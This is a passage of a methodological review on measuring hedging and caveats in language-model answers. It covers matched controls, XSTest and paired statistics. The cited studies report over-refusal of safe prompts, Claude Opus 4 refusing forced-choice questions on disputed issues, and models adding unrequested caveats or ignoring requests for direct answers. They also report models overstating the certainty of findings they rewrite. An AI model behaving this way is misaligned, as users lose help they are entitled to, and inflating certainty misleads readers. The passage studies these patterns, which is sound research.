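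A few experiments on other behaviours use several controls. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations on two contested topics (abortion and Catalan independence), two with settled answers (climate change and Nazism), and one with nothing at stake (pineapple on pizza). Because climate change is political but settled, and pizza is disputed but harmless, the design can separate politics from disagreement, which abortion and pizza alone could not do. Timoneda measured whether models took a position and whether they adapted it to the user, and counted an answer without a position as a refusal. A hedging study would have to score such answers separately from refusals. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) uses three controls, one of which mentions consciousness without asking the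 model to attend to itself.

### What the existing designs hold fixed

Very few studies have used neutral questions as a baseline for hedging, and the closest ones each lack part of the comparison. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found significantly more hedge words in the answers of three models than in therapists' answers to the same questions. Because the study varied only who answered, it can't rule out that the models also hedge more than therapists on neutral topics such as gardening.

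Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) ran the most tightly controlled study of hedging, *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*. They wrote 23 questions about civil and political rights, such as whether a group should have the right to own property, and put them to seven models for 205 national and ethnic groups, changing only the group's name. A response counted as hedged only if two language models both classified it as bringing in an opposing view without firmly rejecting it, so the study measures balancing caveats.

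The effect of group on hedging was statistically significant in four of the seven models. The clearest case was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was also among the four, but it hedged for only 2.4%, or about five groups. No model hedged on slavery or torture for any group, so they are unlikely to be balancing every question out of habit. On average, the models hedged most on the right to take part in elections.

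Changing one name keeps the wording almost identical, but the peoples named have different histories. A question about the right to return raises a live dispute for some peoples and none for others. Javed and colleagues checked whether armed conflict, statelessness or national income explained the differences between groups, and concluded that identity mattered more. Their evidence for that ranking is weak. They compared Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, which was above 0.2 for identity and mostly below 0.1 for conflict and statelessness. But with 4,738 responses spread over 205 groups, chance alone would give a V of about √(204/4738), or 0.21, and six of the seven models had values between 0.20 and 0.24 for hedging. For conflict, which had only four levels, chance would give about 0.03.

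The study also has no neutral set. Javed and colleagues took no hedging as the proper baseline because human rights apply to everyone. That is a reasonable standard for judging the answers, but it doesn't measure how often the same models bring in opposing views on other subjects. *Value Leakage* (2026), which tests whether models favour their own developers, shows one way to measure a baseline with minimal pairs. It tags different AI companies in the same post and includes a version with no tag. Without the untagged version, a gap between two companies could mean that one name raised the model's estimate or that the other lowered it.

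Mirrored political requests keep the topic the same and change the side. *Clash of Languages* builds them from interchangeable phrases, so that "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies" has a counterpart that opposes them. Comparing the responses can show whether a model hedges more for one side. If it hedges equally heavily for both, the comparison shows no difference, even if the topic is causing the hedging. The phrases must also suit the topic, so the researchers dropped "trust" and "political orientation", which didn't offer two opposing positions to argue for.

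Wuhrmann and colleagues held the document fixed and varied the task, turning each court passage, in each of four languages, into 13 requests for translations or summaries. If a model adds a content warning to the translation but not the summary, the passage can't explain the difference. But all 100 passages describe sexual offences or violence, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models add warnings to harmless text. The researchers could have drawn neutral controls from the more than 15,000 rulings they started with, the vast majority of which contained nothing sensitive. Those controls would match the test passages in source and legal style.

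*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) is a good example of documented matching, although it measures refusals rather than hedging. It pairs political prompts with non-political harmful requests of similar severity, reports the average length of each pool (16.1 and 14.0 words), and bases its main estimate on the 58 closest pairs. Close matching did not make up for the small sample of models. Four Chinese models showed 18.4 percentage points more refusal on the political prompts than four American models, but the difference fell to −0.9 points without the two most permissive American models.

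| Design | Held fixed | Changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | Every word but one | A name | Whatever else the name brings with it |
| Mirrored requests | Topic, task and most wording | The side to argue | Hedging that affects both sides equally |
| One document, several requests | The sensitive text | Task and language | How the model treats harmless text |
| XSTest | Alarming words | Whether the request is harmful | Hedging in answers that comply |
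| Matched neutral sets | Form, length, difficulty, agreement and stakes | Topic | Differences that nobody thought to match |

### XSTest and the problem of alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known paired test of overcaution, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A prompt like "How do I kill a Python process?" belongs in the safe set because it is about stopping a computer program. Changing a few words turns it into a question about killing a person. Because the test includes both sets, a model can't pass by refusing everything or by answering everything.

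In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The differences between prompt types are more useful for a hedging study than the total. The model fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed violent phrases in a harmless setting, such as a video game, but only 8 of the 25 about sensitive historical events, such as the Trail of Tears. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to particular words.

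Hedging could be a response to alarming words rather than to the topic, so a neutral set should include some of those words. If a model adds warnings to an answer about killing weeds, then warnings in its answers about violence may be a response to the word "kill". Some of the topic questions should also raise the subject in mild language.

XSTest is now a weak test of overcaution for most assistants. Wuhrmann and colleagues describe it as largely solved, and a model can get a perfect score on the safe prompts by losing its caution altogether. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) refused none of the safe prompts but complied with 41% of the unsafe ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen to give more supportive refusals. It refused 3.6% of the safe prompts but only 17% of the unsafe ones, while the original model refused 59% of the unsafe ones. Both models would look successful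 if tested only on the safe prompts. Similarly, a model that stops adding needless caveats to neutral answers may also have stopped adding useful ones.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) comes closer to testing hedging because it sorts responses to XSTest's safe prompts into refusing, hedging and engaging. But it leaves out the unsafe contrasts, so it can't compare responses to paired safe and unsafe prompts.

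### Checking the controls

To check that paired questions match, people who didn't write them should score each question for stakes and for how far experts agree. The raters should see the questions one at a time in random order, without the pairings or the models' answers. They will notice when a question is about medicine, so the ratings can't be fully blind, but they don't need to know which result the researcher expects. The researcher should drop pairs with clearly different scores before starting the experiment.

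A hedging study also needs to compare neutral topics with one another. If a model hedges twice as often about gardening as about laundry, then a similar gap between medicine and laundry is within the normal variation between topics. *Hidden Topics* (2026) includes a similar check. It asks models how many statements on a list they agree with, then adds a sensitive statement and sees whether the count rises. Adding a placebo statement made no difference, so the longer list could not explain the results. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make them take more risks, and counted an effect only if it fell well outside the range that random alterations produced. A hedging study can get the equivalent range by measuring several neutral topics.

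The scorer should be tested on questions that plainly deserve a hedge, such as "Will it rain in Oslo on this date in ten years?" If it finds no hedging in the answers, the scorer may be missing hedges or the model may be overconfident. Running the scorer on a few handwritten answers with known hedges would show whether the scorer is at fault. This check matters because scoring methods can give very different results. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a search for stock opening phrases found refusals in 53.5% of one model's responses to XSTest's unsafe prompts, while a classifier found them in 97.5% of the same responses.

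Easy questions can cause a floor effect, where scores are so low that they carry little information. In *Demands Are All You Need*, every factual answer scored exactly 0 when the prompt demanded directness. Two models with different habits would look identical on such questions. The paper recommends harder factual questions. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports a related problem with forced yes-or-no answers. The model was almost certain of its answers on 17 of 18 question pairs, even though the experiment had passed all its other planned checks. A small pilot would reveal such problems before the main study.

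A pilot can also reveal questions that only seem to have settled answers. *Demands Are All You Need* included "How many continents are there?" among its factual questions, but all three models scored 3 out of 4 for hedging on it when the prompt invited caveats. The caveats were fair because people count continents differently.

Each question then needs several wordings, and both members of a pair must receive the same changes. When Javed and colleagues added "Given their history" to questions, hedging rose in every model. If only the medical questions contained a phrase like that, its effect would look like a topic effect. In *Clash of Languages*, 88% of the variation in how far a neutral passage leaned to one side was between prompts that shared the same model, language and topic. The share was unchanged when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice, so the wording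 of the prompts was responsible. Political lean isn't hedging, but using one wording per question would carry a large risk of mistaking a wording effect for a topic effect.

Repeated samples deal with the remaining randomness. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent every request three times and attributed 27% of the variation in the outcome to chance differences between repeats. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* uses three wordings and four samples of each. If a study can't do both, new wordings are usually the better choice, because each one also adds a sample, and repeating a badly worded question only measures the bad wording more precisely.

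## How the general habit and the topic effect are estimated

Suppose a researcher puts 200 medical questions and their 200 matched neutral controls to one model, and a scorer marks each answer as hedged or not. The table sorts the pairs by result. (Model A, like the other lettered models below, is invented.)

| Model A | Neutral answer hedged | Neutral answer not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
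| Topic answer hedged | 80 | 44 | 124 |
| Topic answer not hedged | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

Model A hedges on 96 of the 200 neutral questions, so the estimate of its general habit is 48%. It hedges on 124 of the medical questions, or 62%. The topic effect is the difference, 14 percentage points.

Let *a* be the number of pairs hedged on both questions, *b* the number hedged on the topic question only, *c* the number hedged on the neutral question only, and *n* the number of pairs. Then

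general habit = (*a* + *c*) / *n*

topic effect = (*a* + *b*) / *n* − (*a* + *c*) / *n* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

The 80 pairs with two hedged answers and the 60 pairs with none add zero to the sum. The other 60 pairs have one hedged answer each, with 44 differing in one direction and 16 in the other, so the estimate is (44 − 16) / 200 = 0.14.

Psychologists use the same kind of subtraction on questionnaires, because some people tick high numbers whatever the question. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used difference scores to remove this sort of response style from language models' answers about themselves.

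The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one set of pairs to another, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(60 − 28² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.037

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 7 to 21 points. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 62% with 48% as two separate samples would widen the interval to about 4 to 24 points. Without pairing, it would take roughly 350 questions of each kind to get an interval as narrow as the first.

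Pairing reduces the error because some pairs tend to get hedged answers to both questions, perhaps because both are hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that when two models answer the same questions, the more correlated their scores are, the smaller the error in the difference. A hedging study pairs two different questions, so pairing should usually help less. For Model A, it cuts the standard error by about a quarter. Averaging several answers to each question can reduce the error further. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 percentage points with pairing alone and 1 to 2 points with both pairing and averaging.

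McNemar's test asks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = 28 / √60 ≈ 3.6

If the topic made no difference, a result this extreme would occur about three times in 10,000.

In a small pilot, the choice of test version can affect whether a difference is statistically significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, cite a study that tested the airways of 21 children before and after a transplant. Seven children's results changed in one direction and one child's in the other. The formula above gives a *p*-value of 0.034, below the usual 0.05 threshold, while the exact version gives 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version because it misses too many real differences. They recommend either a less strict variant, the mid-*p* test, or the ordinary formula if small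 breaches of the 5% error rate are acceptable.

### Which model is more topic-driven?

Model B hedges on 4% of neutral questions and 30% of medical ones, and Model C on 4% and 14%. The table compares them with Model A in four ways. Odds are the number of hedged answers divided by the number of unhedged ones, and the odds ratio is the odds on the topic divided by the odds on neutral questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
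|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged, neutral questions | 48% | 4% | 4% |
| Hedged, topic questions | 62% | 30% | 14% |
| Difference | 14 points | 26 points | 10 points |
| Odds ratio | 1.8 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Difference as a share of topic hedging | 23% | 87% | 71% |
| Difference as a share of unhedged neutral answers | 27% | 27% | 10% |

Model B's topic effect is twice Model A's when measured as a difference in percentage points and nearly six times Model A's when measured as an odds ratio. Model A has a larger difference than Model C but a smaller odds ratio. On the last measure, which treats the topic as turning plain answers into hedged ones, Models A and B have the same topic effect.

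The disagreement comes from the starting points. An increase from 4% to 14% more than triples the rate, whereas a model that starts at 48% can only slightly more than double its rate. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, states that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. So if two models have different general habits and a topic makes both hedge more, the topic's effect will differ between them on at least one of these scales.

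Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, recommends defining the comparison and its scale before fitting any statistical model. For hedging, the difference between the two rates best shows what users will notice, since 26 extra hedged answers in every hundred is a large change whatever the baseline. The share of hedging on a topic that is due to the topic is closer to what people mean by "topic-driven". On medicine, that share is less than half for Model A, which would do most of its hedging anyway, and more than half for Model B. Reporting both raw rates lets readers work out any of these measures.

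Model B's odds ratio is also sensitive to small changes, because it depends on only eight hedged neutral answers. If there were five, the ratio would be about 17, and if there were eleven, it would be about 7, while the difference would stay between 24 and 28 points. If there were none, the ratio would be infinite. This is a floor effect. A ceiling effect causes the opposite problem, because a model that hedges on 96% of neutral questions can't show a topic effect of more than 4 points. Counting the hedges in each answer may still show a change there, because an answer with one hedge can gain three more.

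### A regression for several models

When a study has more than one model, a regression can estimate the habits and topic effects together. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual form is logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of a hedge = α + β · topic + γ · model + δ · (topic × model) + *u*

Here "topic" is 1 for a medical question and 0 for a neutral one, and "model" is 1 for Model B and 0 for Model A. Each question pair has its own *u*, which is high if both models tend to hedge on that pair. The values below do not include *u*.

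| Term | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | How much does Model A hedge on neutral questions? | −0.08 (odds of 0.92) |
| β | How much does the topic change Model A's hedging? | 0.57 (odds ratio 1.8) |
| γ | How do the models' general habits differ? | −3.10 (B's odds are 0.05 times A's) |
| δ | Does the topic affect Model B more than Model A? | 1.76 (B's odds ratio is 5.8 times A's) |
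| *u* | Which pairs attract hedges anyway? | One value per pair |

In this form, the topic effect is β for Model A and β + δ for Model B.

Including *u* changes the odds ratios. Model A's odds ratio is 1.8 when all the questions are pooled, but about 2.8 (*b* / *c* = 44 / 16) when they are compared within pairs. The paired ratio describes the change in odds for a given pair. The pooled ratio is closer to 1 because it mixes all the questions together, including those that Model A nearly always or never hedges.

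In real data the gap can be wider. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, first in full and then without a crucial detail, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Removing the detail multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.69 in the pooled data, and by 4.12 in a regression that adjusted for differences between questions and between models. Both figures are correct, but if one study of hedging reported a pooled figure and another an adjusted one, readers might see a difference between models that came entirely from the method.

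*Artificial Impressions* (2025) uses a negative binomial regression to model the number of hedge terms in a response. The simpler Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, which may well be false if a few answers contain many hedges.

### Comparing two models or two versions

Difference-in-differences subtracts one topic effect from another:

(B's topic rate − B's neutral rate) − (A's topic rate − A's neutral rate) = 26 − 14 = 12 points

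The interaction term δ is the same comparison on the odds scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives both versions for trials of two treatments. "No interaction" means a result of 0 for differences and 1 for odds ratios, and the same data can meet one condition but not the other.

The method is especially useful when a developer updates a model, because it can separate a change in the general habit from a change in the topic effect. Suppose a new version of Model A hedges on 45% of medical questions, down from 62%, and on 31% of neutral questions, down from 48%. Both rates have fallen by 17 points, so the difference-in-differences is zero. The update has weakened the general habit and left the topic effect at 14 points.

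Before comparing a model with its retrained version, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise. Any comparison of versions could use this check. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change, unless the change is of a kind the judge can't detect.

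Comparisons also have to use the same settings. One of Kaplan's models was retrained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When it could reason first, it answered much like a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment measured harmful tendencies, but researchers studying hedging could also mistake a change in the reasoning setting for a change in the model.

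Finding out whether the topic effect differs between models requires testing the difference directly. A common mistake is to test each model separately and compare which results are significant. Suppose Model A's topic effect is 14 points, with an interval of 7 to 21, and Model B's is 8 points, with an interval of −1 to 17. Only Model A's effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 6 points, with an interval of about −6 to 18 if the estimates are independent, so the data don't show that the models differ. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticises an earlier study of language models for comparing the results of separate tests instead of testing the difference.

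Comparisons between groups of models are also limited by the number of models. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the gap in refusals between political and other harmful requests was 18.4 points larger for four Chinese models than for four American ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them gave a difference at least that large (*p* = 0.243). The smallest possible *p*-value was 1/70, or 0.014. More prompts would have made each model's refusal rate more precise, but a much stronger comparison between countries would have required more models.

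### Where the variation lies

The methods described so far estimate particular effects, whereas variance decomposition divides all the variation in a set of answers among the factors that might explain it. The most relevant large example is *Clash of Languages*, which covered 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics but measured political position rather than hedging.

For each of the 2,464 combinations, or cells, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart. They then recorded where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. The last column shows what each share would mean if the scores had measured hedging.

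| Source of variation | Share of variance | Equivalent for hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.04% | Some models hedge more on every topic |
| Topic | 3.13% | All models hedge more on some topics |
| Model × topic | 0.06% | A topic affects some models more than others |
| Language | 1.01% | All models hedge more in some languages |
| Language × topic | 6.42% | A topic attracts more hedging in some languages |
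| Other interactions | 1.33% | Models differ in how they respond to languages |
| Within cells | 88.02% | Answers differ within one model, language and topic |

The researchers attribute the within-cell share to the wording of the prompts. "Wording" here includes the type of text requested, such as a news article or a report, and its focus, such as cost or safety. Differences between prompts that affected all the models alike explain at most 45.3% of the within-cell variance. The rest could come from each model's own reactions to a prompt or from errors in the scoring.

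The 88% within-cell share applies to single passages. Averaging ten passages divides the within-cell variance by ten, to 8.8 on the same scale, while the other sources still add up to 12. Signal therefore makes up about 58% of the variance in cell averages.

Differences between models are also small in *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages in a conversation bias models' judgements. They accounted for 2.6% of the variance, and differences between the judged items accounted for 6.6%. The remaining 91% or so was within cells.

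A decomposition measures only how models differ, so models could have a general habit even if the share for "model" were small. If all eleven hedged on 60% of questions on every topic, the model share would be zero. The size of the habit still has to be estimated from the neutral rate.

A judge in *Clash of Languages* scored hedging from 1 to 5 in passages for and against each position, and an appendix reports the gap between the two sides. All 11 models hedged more when arguing against the position, by 0.43 points on average, ranging from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Aya Expanse 32B. As with other mirrored requests, the gap leaves out any hedging that both sides share. The study reports no hedging scores for neutral requests and no variance decomposition of hedging, so its results can't separate the general habit from the effect of the topic.

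Because rewording a prompt can change a model's answer substantially, measuring the effect of a particular edit requires a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a researcher who changes a patient's gender in a medical prompt and finds that the model's answer changes. The model may be sensitive to gender, or it may react to any edit. The study compared the effects of such edits with those of other rewording, and the effect of changing gender was often no larger.

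*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate people's writing, points out that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions about only that model and prompt.

### Repeated questions and many topics

The interval for Model A assumes 200 independent pairs. If the researcher had instead written 40 pairs with five wordings each, and results for wordings of the same pair had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple. The interval would widen from 7–21 points to about 1–27, so the evidence for the same estimate would be much weaker.

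Clustered standard errors account for the similarity between related questions by treating each group of them as a unit. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and estimated the error by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. In a hedging study, the cluster should be the matched pair with all its wordings and repeats.

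Repeats of the same wording are easier to handle because the researcher can average them first. In Miller's worked example, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour under study and may increase the variation between questions.

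Testing many topics raises the chance of a false discovery. If a model has no topic effects, testing 14 independent topics at the 5% level gives a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Sadi and colleagues used for their six main tests, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of *m* with 0.05 × *k* / *m*. With 14 topics, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.0036 to be significant when no other *p*-value meets its threshold.

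The correction doesn't make the estimates more accurate. The largest measured topic effect is probably partly due to chance, so it will tend to be smaller in a second study.

### When the difference is not significant

Model D hedges on both questions in 20 of 50 pairs, on the topic question only in 8, on the neutral question only in 6, and on neither in 16. The topic effect is 4 points and far from significant. The 95% interval runs from about −11 to 19 points, so Model D could have a larger topic effect than Model A. This result is not enough to conclude that the topic makes no difference and that Model D hedges only out of habit.

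*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a compressed model performs as well as the original, which can't detect any difference if they use too few questions. It recommends two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin too small to matter, then tests whether the difference is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fit entirely inside the margin.

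If the two answers differ in 30% of pairs and the true topic effect is zero, a study needs about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within 5 points of zero. A 10-point margin requires only about 260 pairs, but a model that hedges on 57% of medical questions and 48% of neutral ones could still count as unaffected by the topic.

Sadi and colleagues found that models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to questions with a missing detail and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions. The abstract describes the first group as "hedged no more often" than the second because the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27), which leaves out the 5-point gap. A rough interval that treats the answers as independent runs from 2 percentage points less hedging when a detail is missing to 12 points more, so an effect large enough to matter is still possible.

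With plenty of data, a test can detect a difference too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages for four models. All four differences were under 5 points, and the study counted differences within 10 points as too small to matter.

Showing convincingly that the topic effect is close to zero would not establish a general habit, because a model that almost never hedges has no topic effect either. The evidence of a habit in Model D is that it hedged in 26 of its 50 answers to neutral questions, a rate of 52% with an interval of about 38% to 66%. If all 50 questions were about gardening, the habit might be limited to that topic.

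## How phrasing, task and language change hedging

A figure such as Model D's general habit of 52% applies only to the way the questions were asked. The same model may hedge far more or far less on the same questions if users say what kind of answer they want, give it a different task or write in another language.

### Inviting caveats and forbidding them

The most direct test is the experiment in *Demands Are All You Need*, from February 2026. It gave 50 factual and 50 opinion questions to three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received every question in three versions, producing 900 responses. One version invited the model to "share any caveats or nuances you think are important". Another added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." The third added nothing. The table gives the average hedging scores, on a scale from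 0 to 4.

| | Invites caveats | Adds nothing | Demands a straight answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gap | 1.57 | 1.52 | 0.43 |

One question was about the best programming language for beginners. The answer to the invitation began with the caveat that the best choice "often depends on their goals", while the answer to the demand began with "Python is the best programming language for beginners."

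The demand cut opinion scores by 1.16 and factual scores by only 0.07, because the factual answers already had almost no hedging. The invitation raised scores for both kinds of question by almost the same amount (0.79 and 0.74). The paper's finding that wording matters more for opinion questions is therefore true only of the demand.

The paper describes the three versions as levels of "imperativeness", or how commanding a prompt is. But one version asks for caveats and another forbids them, so a model that simply followed instructions would produce the same pattern whatever the tone. A test of tone would need a commanding prompt that doesn't mention qualifiers, such as "Answer this now", and a polite one that asks for a direct answer.

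A first-year high school student wrote the paper with a mentor and posted it on the forum LessWrong. Each model answered each prompt only once, and the analysis treats all 900 responses as independent, although each question produced nine of them. The main result holds despite both problems. Even if each average of 150 responses were only as informative as 50 independent ones, the drop from 2.38 to 0.43 would still be about 13 standard errors.

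The evidence for differences between models is much weaker. Claude hedged most overall, with an average of 1.05 against 0.86 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper calls these figures baselines, but they are averages over all three wordings. With nothing added to the prompt, Claude scored 0.89 and the other two 0.80, a gap that could easily be chance. Claude's lead comes mostly from its stronger response when invited to add caveats (1.99 against 1.53 and 1.26), which doesn't show that it has a stronger general habit of hedging.

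The demand for a straight answer also failed occasionally. Claude answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that this answer was misleading because ethics doesn't work that way. The response scored 3. Gemini sometimes explained why it would not follow the instruction.

### A larger study of wording

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the closest larger study, collected 129,156 judgements from four models. It took 2,939 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and retold them in different ways without changing the conflict. To measure hedging, it subtracted the number of hedges from the number of confident words, such as "clearly", and divided the result by the length of the model's explanation.

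Telling the story in the third person had the largest effect, a shift towards confidence of 0.082 per 100 words, or about one word in 1,200. A first-person retelling produced a shift of 0.048. Both retellings dropped the forum's own vocabulary, which may explain part of the effect. Adding a line in which the narrator accepts blame moved the explanations slightly towards hedging, and adding a line of self-justification moved them slightly towards confidence. Rewording the story without adding instructions on how to answer therefore had little effect on hedging here, although every prompt in this part of the study required a verdict, which may have limited the hedging.

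Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt contained only the dilemma, models withheld a verdict in 21.0% of responses, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% under two prompts that asked for one. This fits the finding that models commit themselves more when a prompt tells them to, but it doesn't confirm the size of the effect on hedging, because a withheld verdict is not a hedge. Another model also had to infer the verdicts from free text, a task on which two human annotators agreed only moderately.

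Leaving out part of a question can also change the answer's style. Sadi and colleagues put 100 opinion questions to five models, once in full and once with a detail missing. Raters judged 67.8% of the answers to the full questions to be balanced, compared with 27.0% of the answers to the incomplete ones. Some of the drop may be due to the models asking for clarification, as they did on about a third of the incomplete factual questions.

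### Refusals that disappear when arguments are supplied

Some models refuse to answer even when the prompt demands a choice. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested models on 107 disputed issues in the United States, from gun control to fighting in hockey. Every prompt required a choice between A and B, with instructions such as "You must pick one." Claude Opus 4 still refused more than 30% of the time on 19 of the issues, including gun control (83.3%), reparations for slavery (74.4%) and abortion (37.8%). The other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused 0.2% of the time on average, so the habit was specific to Opus 4 rather than general to Claude models.

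Opus 4's refusals almost vanished when the prompt included arguments about the issue, even with equal numbers on each side. Persuasion is unlikely to explain this, since balanced arguments don't favour either answer. The arguments may instead have turned a request for the model's opinion into a request to weigh the evidence supplied, but Triedman and Shmatikov did not test this. Replacing the arguments with unrelated text of the same length would at least show whether any extra text has the same effect.

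The experiment can't show whether hedging fell too, because a program searched each response for a choice of A or B and recorded everything else as "Other". It would count "A, although reasonable people disagree" the same as a plain "A". In free-form answers, hedging could even rise as refusals fell, because a model that takes a position has a claim it can qualify.

### Rewriting other people's claims

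Models often make other people's claims sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the scientific ones as newspaper reports and simplified the radiology ones for patients. An LLM judge then compared each output with its source, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that sounded more certain. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which certainty rose or fell.

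| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In one case, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and Qwen3's paraphrase stated it as the cause. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama on the scientific sentences, where increases and decreases were about equally common, and Llama on radiology, where decreases were more common.

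This is evidence that a model doesn't apply one cautious style to everything it writes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both this study and *Demands Are All You Need*. It hedged more than the other two models when invited to add caveats. But when it rewrote findings as news, it made 49.6% of them sound more certain and only about 25% less certain. A model with one cautious style should have lowered the certainty more often than it raised it.

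A model might instead shift every text towards one level of certainty. Some results fit this idea. Four of the five models made 50–75% of the most tentative scientific sentences more certain and 20–50% of the most confident ones less certain. But increases were more common, so that level would have to be fairly confident, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's answers to opinion questions. Claude and Gemini also made about 20% of the already confident scientific sentences more certain.

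Claude changed the certainty of 48.1% of the scientific sentences when paraphrasing them and 74.8% of the same sentences when writing news. Journalistic habits may explain part of the increase, since the outputs used phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". People writing news changed the certainty of only 23.9% of the findings, though they had different aims and more context.

Telling the models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and not invent anything only reduced the average rate of change in news writing from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as news.

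These figures measure changes from a source, so they don't show whether models use fewer hedges when rewriting than when answering questions. There is a little evidence on hedge words in summaries. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges and was less likely to remove formal ones.

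### What users say about themselves

Sadi and colleagues also tested whether a user's stated identity changes how often models add safety caveats. They asked five models 50 questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, either with no introduction or with the user introduced as a physician, a pharmacology researcher or a patient. Answers contained a safety caveat 90.8% of the time with no introduction, 94.4% for the physician, 89.6% for the researcher and 99.2% for the patient. Claiming expertise did not significantly reduce how often caveats appeared.

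The result for patients is harder to interpret. The introduction was "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", which mentions medication even when the question is about ladders. Sadi and colleagues therefore don't attribute the increase to the user being a patient. They also didn't test a non-medical introduction, such as "I'm a postman", to show whether any personal detail would have an effect. Caveats already appeared in 90.8% of the answers to anonymous users, which left little room for an increase.

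On a separate set of 50 medical questions, all three introductions lengthened answers from an average of 188 words to between 259 and 268. The extra length alone could raise the share of hedged responses.

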